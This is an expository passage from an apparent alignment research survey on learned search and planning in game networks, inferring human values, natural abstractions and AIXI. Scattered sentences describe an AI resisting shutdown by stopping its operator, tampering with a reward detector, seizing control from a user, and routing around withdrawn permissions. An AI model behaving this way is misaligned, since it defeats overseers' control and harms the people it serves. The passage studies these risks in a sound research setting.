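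The training objective didn't cause this. Sandmann and colleagues tested the same puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training data, and on average it put 93% of the weight on the right move. The network seems to have learned a caution that is sensible in most games but overrides its calculations in these puzzles. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined Leela's moves would wrongly predict its move in thousands of positions. A language model might similarly contain a search that rarely affects its output until it gets an unusual prompt.

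### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network that learns the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model or planner.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's activity to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions traced routes between boxes and targets, which the network extended from both ends at once. To check that the agent used these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, and added activity representing the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with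 about 30% after random changes of similar size. In levels where the routes were for a box, the agent pushed it along the long one in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the one with the highest value. Their network had plans, since a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. It also sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time to improve its plan before making an irreversible move. But they couldn't find any representation of how good a plan was, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in their sense.

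*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in the same network. The network stores its plan in "path channels", most of which represent movement in one direction. Erasing the contents of 59 of these channels lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by about 10%. Learned weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and removes its last few steps, so another route can form. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

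It is still unclear whether this network is a mesa-optimiser. Possible routes compete and one wins, which resembles search. But the competitors are pieces of routes, and nobody has found an objective that scores them, unless the strength of the activity counts as a score. Researchers know much of the network's mechanism, but that isn't enough to settle the question under Hubinger and co-authors' definition, which looked precise because it referred to mechanism. Applying it here also requires definitions of "search" and "explicitly represented".

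Some of the search that language models do is visible. For example, an agent that drafts three fixes for a bug, runs the tests on each and keeps the best is selecting among candidates. But the objective is in the tests and the user's instructions, so it is debatable whether the search or its objective is "internal".

### Can a strong optimiser stay in its domain?

AlphaGo searched very hard, but only over positions on a Go board. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, asks whether there are powerful optimisers whose domain is inherently limited in this way, and what theory would explain the limit. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* hypothesises that people could safely build very powerful optimisers if their domains were limited like this. It compares such optimisers to electricity, which can kill but stays in the wires.

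According to another Dovetail entry, *Agents are dangerous*, the domain of an agent that searches for plans is limited only by its world model. AlphaGo's model contains stones and rules. If another Go program's model also included its power supply and a person who might switch it off, stopping that person would become one way to avoid losing. More computing power makes AlphaGo better at Go, but it could make the other program dangerous.

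A narrow world model may not be enough, because training can select for effects that the model doesn't represent. Suppose developers trained a Go program against people online and rewarded it for winning. Training would favour any style of play that made opponents angry and careless, even if the program had no concept of an opponent's mood. AlphaGo improved largely by playing against itself, so its training did not select for such play.

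Engineers choose electrical insulation knowing what voltage it can withstand, but nobody can say how much optimisation a given restriction will contain. Dovetail adds that some limits might be only temporary, as when very pure water stays liquid below freezing until something disturbs it. *Agents are dangerous* describes one way a limit could stop holding. An agent that learns its world model from experience might begin to model itself, and it could then choose to change its own design.

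A strong optimiser can have a narrow domain if its task is narrow, as in Go. But a system that runs a company needs a model of people, including those who might switch it off. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes confining a system's effects to a safe region and ensuring that operators can interrupt anything that starts to escalate. The system could still know about the outside world, but someone would have to specify which effects count, and almost any action has some effect outside its intended domain.

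### What an evaluator could do with a definition

Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes a bet that an AI system's safety depends largely on general properties, such as how strong an optimiser it is, whether its domain is limited, and how closely its structure resembles an ideal agent's. If that is right, an evaluator with good definitions could examine a model before release and report what it steers towards, how strongly, and which parts of the world it can affect.

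The evaluator could also enforce limits. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of options averages about 8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, compared with 13.3 for a system that always takes the best of 10,000. A regulator could in principle set a maximum between those values. But the number would be meaningless without an agreed baseline, because the eight bits of selection that would find an unusually good draft among an expert's drafts would still give gibberish if the options were random strings of letters.

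Flint's definition suggests a test that evaluators can already run. They can block the route a coding agent normally takes to a result, for example by withdrawing a permission, and see whether it reports the problem or reaches the same result another way. An agent that keeps finding new routes is steering towards that result, whatever its internal structure. But evaluators have to guess which results to watch, and can test only a few of the obstacles the agent will meet in use. A structural definition might let them read the target from the model's weights instead. Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest they would also have to check that any search they found controls what the model does.

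## What are human values, as something a machine could be given?

An evaluator who could read an AI system's goal from its weights would still need something to compare it with. Comparing it with what people value raises three questions: which facts about people determine their values, whether an observer can infer those values from behaviour, and whose concepts to state them in, given that an AI may not categorise the world as people do.

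Suppose Dana is on a diet. When she orders dessert a week ahead, she picks fruit. When someone puts a cake in front of her, she eats a slice and later says she wishes she hadn't. Most people would conclude that she wants to keep to her diet but gives in to temptation, and that a good assistant would keep cake out of her sight.

Economists who work with *revealed preferences* define what Dana wants by what she chooses, which makes it hard to say that she ever chose badly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) instead defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. Under this definition, people can value things they have never thought about, but Dana judges the cake differently before, during and after eating it, so someone has to decide which judgement counts.

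### One slice of cake, five explanations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is 1 and fruit is worth 2 units more than cake, the person picks fruit about 88% of the time. This treats mistakes as random noise. Dana eats the cake nearly every time it is in front of her, so her mistakes aren't random, and an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that she wants the cake.

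Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without assuming how rational the person is. They describe the person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. They suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π and must find the pair that produced it, with p(R) = π.

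At least five pairs fit Dana.

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive: plans well unless dessert is in front of her | Keeping to the diet | Keep cake out of sight |
| The same planner, but it reverses the reward before planning | Breaking the diet | Serve cake at every meal |
| Rational | 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does | Leave her alone |
| Anti-rational: always picks the lowest-scoring action | −1 point for doing whatever she in fact does | Make her do the opposite |
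| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward | None | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

Dana's regret doesn't help us choose between the five pairs, because what she says afterwards is also part of her policy, which all five predict. For any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores that function and outputs π, so every reward function is compatible with every behaviour.

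An assistant can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Under the usual prior, each extra bit of length halves a pair's probability.

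Any pair that fits Dana yields her policy once we apply the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few short instructions also turn the policy into the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs in the table, so these are close to the simplest possible. The impulsive pair must contain more information, because it separates what Dana wants from what she does by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people must specify how much of each price was due to bias, and why the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

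Suppose Dana's policy takes a million bits to describe, the indifferent pair takes 100 more and the impulsive pair takes 1,000 more. The prior then favours the indifferent pair by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰, and no further observation can change this, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Simplicity also barely distinguishes what Dana wants from its opposite, because the pair that reverses her reward differs from the impulsive pair by little more than two minus signs.

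Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, given a programming language in which the instructions that build them are short. They conjecture, with only a qualitative argument, that the sensible pair is more complex. Someone might discover a compact theory of human error that made the sensible pair a few bits simpler than the degenerate ones, but a different programming language could reverse so small a difference. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't help either.

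In physics, this kind of ambiguity is harmless because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, an engineer can use either of two theories that make all the same predictions. The ambiguity matters for an assistant, which would serve Dana cake at every meal if it picked the wrong pair for her.

If behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone values, the mechanism that produces it might. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If her algorithm calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she seems to want the money. If it estimates Bob's strength from his manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she seems to want to flatter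 him. But this works only if we know which variable in the algorithm stands for the cards and which for Bob's manner, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

IRL researchers usually assume a planner and ask what they can then learn about the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the standard assumptions, including perfect and Boltzmann rationality. Several reward functions still fit any given policy. This does no harm if the AI uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but it may do harm in a new one. Suppose Dana always presses the top button on a vending machine, which delivers a fruit bar. Her reward might be for the fruit bar or for pressing that button, and the difference starts to matter if someone restocks the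 machine so that a different button delivers the fruit bar.

Watching a person in more environments helps an observer identify their reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a certain kind of noisily rational person, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors (the weight a person gives to a reward one period later). Suppose eating cake brings *c* units of pleasure now and declining it brings *h* units of health next year. With a discount factor of γ, and β equal to 1, the log-odds of eating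 the cake are *c* − γ*h*. If someone with γ = 0.9 has log-odds of −4, and someone with the same tastes but γ = 0.4 has log-odds of +1, then *h* must be 10 and *c* must be 5.

None of this removes Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, since their observer already knows what Dana would do in every environment. This approach also relies on knowing the discount factors. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose Dana is indifferent between a slice of cake now, worth 1 unit, and a health benefit in five years. An observer who assumes she discounts by 1% a week will infer that the benefit is worth about 14 units, while one who assumes 2% will infer about 191.

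Some researchers build known biases into the planner. Dana's habit of choosing fruit in advance and cake on the spot fits *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. An algorithm that allows for this can predict her choices well, but someone still has to specify whether it should correct the steep discounting as an error or respect it as a preference.

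Two theoretical results from 2026 drop the assumption that the person already knows what is good for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film-watcher trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which genre is best for them but has no general way to learn how much they value the others. If the person's choices instead settle into a Boltzmann pattern, the observer can learn those values too, because such a person keeps choosing their second and third favourites at rates that reflect how much they like them.

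Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive their own experiences. Suppose one café serves Dana a good meal 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, but she mistakes half of the bad meals for good ones. She will then choose between them exactly as an unbiased person would choose between cafés with rates of 80% and 60%. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than chance at telling Dana from the unbiased person, however long they watch.

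They also show that an observer who intervenes can detect *confirmation bias*, in which people overlook bad experiences more often the surer they are that something is good. The observer makes the person eat at a favourite café for a while and ensures that every meal is bad. An unbiased person then leaves, while a biased one stays. The test may not work for someone whose misperception doesn't depend on their beliefs. Few people would want an assistant that tested them like this, but Biechy and colleagues also describe a gentler version that never overrides a person's choices.

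Despite these limits, IRL works well in some narrow domains. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use. Google researchers learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Most travellers know roughly what they want from a route, and a route recommender has little opportunity to change the world they travel in. People are less clear about how they want to live, and a system acting on those preferences would have more opportunity to change their world.

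### When the terms of a goal disappear

Even if Dana could state her values perfectly, an AI would still have to find the things she mentioned in its own world model. The diamond-maximising agent from MIRI's early work shows how this can fail. Suppose its utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Once the agent learns quantum physics and adopts a model that no longer lists atoms, the function can't assign a number to any state.

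de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*, after "ontology", the set of things and states that a model contains. Programmers can avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But an agent rewarded for the readings of a diamond detector could do just as well by tampering with the detector.

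de Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal. The agent looks for a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, and another map back, such that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. It then gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and discovers that it has five. The best maps from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, and the new middle cell with each of the old inner cells about half the time. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

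Other goals give odder results. Under the same map, an agent told to stand in the second cell from the left would give the new middle cell about half the full value, and it isn't clear whether this is right. People face such cases too. Chemists treat a diamond grown in a laboratory as a diamond, but some buyers don't. Whether it counts as one depends on why the buyer wanted a diamond, and a translation that preserves only predictions leaves out that reason. De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it is too slow for large ones.

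### Values about things nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that the same difficulty affects nearly everything people care about. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what is observed. Dana values her health, a latent variable that she infers from evidence such as the number on her bathroom scale. She wants to be healthy, not just to believe that she is, so an assistant that tampered with the scale would not be helping her.

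Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If a genocide in a remote country appears in none of the pictures, people won't rank that world lower for it. When they see mass graves, it is probably in pictures of news reports, so the AI may learn that people object to the news coverage. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve this, because they would have to predict the consequences. Someone from a premodern society could not have ranked a plan involving genetic engineering, because nothing in their world model corresponded to it.

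Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Dana might be dieting to rid her body of "toxins" that don't exist. If her assistant adopts her model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but a better model won't contain the variable she cares about. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

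This problem remains even if the observer knows the planner. Wentworth assumes a perfectly rational person, and behaviour still leaves some of that person's values undetermined. If Dana cares about strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect, her choices can't reveal how much she cares. Wentworth does think some concepts, such as "tree", pick out patterns that any capable mind would find useful for prediction. Theorems about shared concepts are attempts to make this precise.

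### Should preferences be the target?

So far, the difficulty has been finding out what people prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people willingly trade cost against comfort, but they object to treating one reward function as a summary of everything a person values.

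One of their reasons is that no utility function can represent a preferential gap, where someone neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. A person might have such a gap between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. The usual reward functions also score each moment separately, so they can't represent the value of keeping a promise unless the description of the current moment includes the promise.

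A deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons. Dana may have taken the cake because refusing would have seemed rude to her host. A record that she preferred cake to fruit leaves out that reason, so it is a poor guide to what she would want if she were eating alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such a decision in three stages. She evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and courtesy, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then acts.

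Preferences also change, sometimes because of the AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, and that a standard based only on satisfying preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. An assistant that persuaded Dana to give up her diet would satisfy her new preferences well. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar danger in their framework. Since an irrational person achieves less of what they want than they could, an AI that maximised the person's true reward would gain by taking control away from them.

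Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles and negotiated among the people affected. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which for Dana might mean reminding her once about the diet and then respecting her answer. Developers' written specifications of model behaviour already work partly this way. This approach avoids having to settle what Dana truly wants before deciding how an assistant should treat her. But "good assistant", "reminder" and "respect" are also concepts in people's models of the world, so the pointers problem applies to them too.

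### Teaching values without a definition

Perhaps none of this needs solving in advance. Parents teach children to be kind through examples, stories and corrections, although neither parent nor child could define kindness. Much of the argument for this reply comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who note that people constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People could not have learned these from behaviour alone, but developers can train a machine on the judgements themselves. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain each other's behaviour, and a current chatbot told Dana's story will readily say that she gave in to temptation.

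A machine might also learn how people go wrong, for example by watching them at tasks where the reward is known. If Dana plays chess to win, an observer could infer from her blunders how far ahead she plans, and use this to interpret her choices elsewhere. This assumes that she makes similar errors in chess and in other decisions. Skalse and Abate report that an earlier attempt to learn people's biases and then their rewards ran into significant practical difficulties.

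Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from sensibly using limited time and memory. This gives a reason to reject the anti-rational Dana, since nobody saves effort by working out the best option and then choosing the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which biases were efficient in the environments where people evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it depends on assuming that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

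The reply refutes the claim that values must be defined before a machine can learn them. The impossibility theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about human error, but parents, children and language models all make assumptions about it. It is less certain how far those assumptions are shared. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people who heard an argument changed their minds about which of two choices was rational. A machine trained on such judgements has to average them or favour some over others.

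Parents also have some advantages that developers lack. A child has a brain much like theirs, and a child who slightly misunderstands kindness can do only limited harm before someone corrects the mistake. If human value is as fragile under strong optimisation as some theorems suggest, a powerful AI would have less room for error. It would also need to act on what it had learned, since it could explain Dana's lapse without wanting to help her. And its idea of health or temptation would have to agree with Dana's even in situations that no person has ever judged.

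## Will an AI's concepts match ours?

Developers can aim an assistant at Dana's health only if its world model contains something that matches what she means by "health". Wentworth thinks a match is likely. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world has compact summaries that omit nearly all the detail but still predict well, and that many different minds, including people and trained networks, will learn the same ones.

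Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain the reasoning with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise washes out those effects before they reach it. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, as would nearly anything else that had to deal with the cat. Most events have no predictable effect far away, so systems with different goals need the same few facts.

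The natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. Two systems might keep the same information about a spinning gear but represent it with different concepts, with one tracking speed and temperature and the other tracking odd combinations of the two. An advanced AI might also use concepts that people could never learn. If all the claims hold, and human values are natural abstractions, even crude alignment methods might work. If only simpler human concepts are natural, researchers could at least expect to find those concepts inside an AI. The hypothesis is hard to refute as stated, because it covers only most systems, so a defender can call any two systems that disagree an exception.

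### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version. Divide some data into parts. A latent variable is a *natural latent* over those parts if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: the parts are independent given the latent. Once an observer knows it, seeing one part doesn't help to predict another.
- *Redundancy*: the parts all carry the latent, so an observer can still work it out after dropping any one of them.

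Suppose a coin's bias (its chance of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times. To someone who doesn't know the bias, the flips are correlated, since one head raises the chance of another from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one flip from the others, so mediation holds exactly. If 620 flips land heads, the best estimate of the bias is 0.6198, give or take about 0.015, and dropping one of the heads only moves it to 0.6194. All 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, of which the last flip adds only 0.0007 bits on average. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

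*Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier statement of the theory, points out that the exact number of heads is not a natural latent. Anyone who knows that there were 620 heads and has seen 999 of the 1,000 flips can deduce the last one, so the flips aren't independent given the count. Two flips have no good natural latent, because they give too little information about the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem uses a stricter form of redundancy, in which each part must determine the latent on its own. A single coin flip is not enough to determine the coin's bias, so they group the flips into batches. A batch of 500 flips gives the bias to within about 0.02, and two such batches can serve as the parts.

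### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The exact case has a short proof. If Alice's latent is redundant, she can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so her two calculations are independent too. They always give the same answer, which is possible only if the answer is constant for that value of Bob's latent. Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, she can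 calculate it from either part, so it is redundant.

Temperature is their standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the molecules in distant chunks are otherwise independent. An alien physicist might have no word for temperature and explain the link between two chunks by tracking every molecule in between, but would still have all the information needed to calculate the temperature.

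Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure errors as entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. If Bob's latent violates mediation by at most ε_med bits, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the worked example, someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because knowing only that heads came up more often leaves the batches correlated,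 and 900 heads in one still makes about 900 in the other more likely. The bound also gets looser as the number of parts grows, which is another reason to group the data.

### Condensation

A natural latent puts everything the parts share into one variable, but people have many concepts, each of which applies to only some things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is an attempt to define when such a system of concepts is the right one. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to running an information desk. Clerks keep the answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest arrives with some questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two notebooks contain the same material, a clerk fetches it twice whenever a guest needs both, so shared material is best kept in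 its own notebook, tagged with exactly the questions it helps to answer.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Stored separately, each word takes 2 bits, so answering a question about two words takes 4 bits. The two words contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. If the topic is stored once and tagged with all three words, the question needs only 3 bits. If the topic is tagged with only the second and third words, a question about the first two takes 4 bits again.

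Eisenstat proved that any two systems of latents that score close to the minimum must roughly agree. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with all of them hold about the same information in both systems. The result covers hierarchies of concepts, which natural latents don't. But Demski notes that some data have no arrangement that gets near the minimum, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) describes an ordinary scene in which an observer can work out a tree's overall shape from scattered points, and a branch's shape from points near the branch. The two concepts separate cleanly if the tree is much bigger than the branch, but otherwise the current conditions for matching concepts one to one may fail.

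Kirchner also applied the score to features from a small language model, GPT-2 small, and from an even smaller one. A *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a network's activity using features that are mostly switched off, scored better than older statistical methods on the openings of children's stories. In a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had come first, the autoencoder scored worse than one of those methods because each of its features represented a single word. Kirchner acknowledges that none of this tests Eisenstat's theorem. A direct test would train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their best concepts match.

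### Which objections still stand

When Chan and colleagues wrote their critique, many of the arguments were only sketches, and some theorems applied only at infinite distance. Such theorems are a poor fit for a gear, whose rotation matters across a room. The 2025 theorem has a full proof and finite error bounds, so it largely resolves both complaints.

It doesn't answer their complaint about encoding. Suppose Bob's latent is a scrambled copy of Alice's, made with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Bob's latent then determines Alice's, which is a perfect translation under the theorem, but nobody could compute that translation, so it wouldn't help an engineer searching an AI for the concept of health.

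How to divide a system into parts also remains an open question. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a line. The particles' two positions carry redundant information, since either one reveals the side, but their midpoint and the distance between them don't. One reply is that physics acts locally, so regions of space are the obvious parts. This works well for a gas but less well for a concept whose evidence lies in words, motives and consequences. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division.

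Finally, no one has proved that training produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with little room to store information would tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that has to cope with missing data would tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible, but only experiments can show whether networks learn this way.

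### Do trained networks converge?

The evidence up to 2023 was mixed. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a chess program that learned several human chess concepts without being taught them. They also cite a study of small networks trained on group theory problems. These networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and were trained on the data in the same order.

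In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which predicts that networks' representations will converge as the networks grow larger and more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the underlying idea is that pictures and sentences are partial views of the same reality. To test the hypothesis, researchers take, for example, 1,000 captioned photographs. A vision network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For every item, the researchers find the ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many neighbours the networks share. Unrelated networks would share about 1%. Huh and colleagues reported that agreement rises with scale, both on this kind of measure and on others that compare all the distances at once.

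Part of that rise was an artefact of how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider networks score as more alike even when they have nothing in common. If two networks produce pure noise, with 1,000 numbers for each of 1,000 photographs, a standard overall measure puts their similarity at about 0.5 out of 1. With 4,000 numbers per photograph, the score rises to about 0.8. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 24-layer networks have 576.

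To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, repeat the comparison many times, and count only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling produces. After this correction, most of the convergence on overall measures disappears. Agreement remains about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions: whether networks agree locally or globally, and whether they agree about relations or about distances. The paper adds a global measure that doesn't compare distances between models. It links all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of connections, then counts the connections the two models share. On this measure, larger vision and language models do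 converge, even after the correction. The trend weakens when the lengths of the connections must match as well, but that requirement is so strict that models with quite similar geometry could still score badly. Under the setting the paper calls moderate, a 1% difference in a connection's length between the models cuts its weight to 0.37 of a matching connection's, and a 10% difference cuts it to less than a ten-thousandth.

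So there is good evidence that larger models increasingly agree on which things are alike. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a shared concept such as "dog" should bring pictures of dogs and sentences about dogs together. But none of these studies checks mediation or redundancy, so they don't test for natural latents. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may partly be converging on human habits of description. Researchers have begun to look beyond such data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that predict the effects of actions, and *The Platonic Brain* (2026) examines ones trained on electrical recordings from the brain.

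### From temperature to honesty

The translation theorem doesn't show that "honesty" or "harm" has a natural latent, and neither would complete agreement about dogs. To apply the theorem to honesty, we would first have to choose the parts, perhaps what someone says at work and what they say at home. Redundancy requires each part to reveal how honest the person is, which fails for anyone who is truthful with colleagues but lies to their spouse. Mediation requires honesty to explain everything the two parts have in common, but they also share the speaker's vocabulary, worries and friends. We could add these to the latent, but the theorem would then translate the whole bundle without separating out honesty.

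The concept of harm raises a further problem, because people can agree on every physical effect of an operation and still disagree about whether it harmed the patient. Natural latents are variables that explain observations, so they may not settle a disagreement that isn't about what anyone will observe.

The error bound is also an average, and a low average error guarantees little under strong optimisation. Suppose an AI's concept of harm differs from ours in one situation in a million, and nothing distinguishes those situations from the rest. The remaining uncertainty is only about 0.00002 bits, so the translation is excellent by the theorem's standard. But an AI that searched hard for plans it considered harmless might find exactly those situations, as in the theorems where a value function is wrong at a single state.

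The theorem's premise may also fail. The theorem applies only to those parts of the world about which both minds make the same predictions. An AI that understood medicine or economics much better than people do would make different predictions, most often in unfamiliar situations, where its users would be least likely to notice that its idea of harm differed from theirs.

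## How can an agent model a world that contains it?

Theorems about translating between two world models assume that each mind already has a model. An AI system has to build its model on a computer that is a tiny part of the world, and it also has to predict its own choices. The most complete classical definition of an ideal agent avoids this difficulty by placing the agent outside its world.

### AIXI

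Marcus Hutter proposed this agent, called AIXI, in 2000. At step *k* of a life that lasts *m* steps, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum covers every program that turns the actions a_1 to a_m into the observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so one that is ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. The sum excludes programs whose output disagrees with what AIXI has already observed. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The other sums average this over what the environment might send back, and each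 "max" assumes that AIXI will take the best action at that step.

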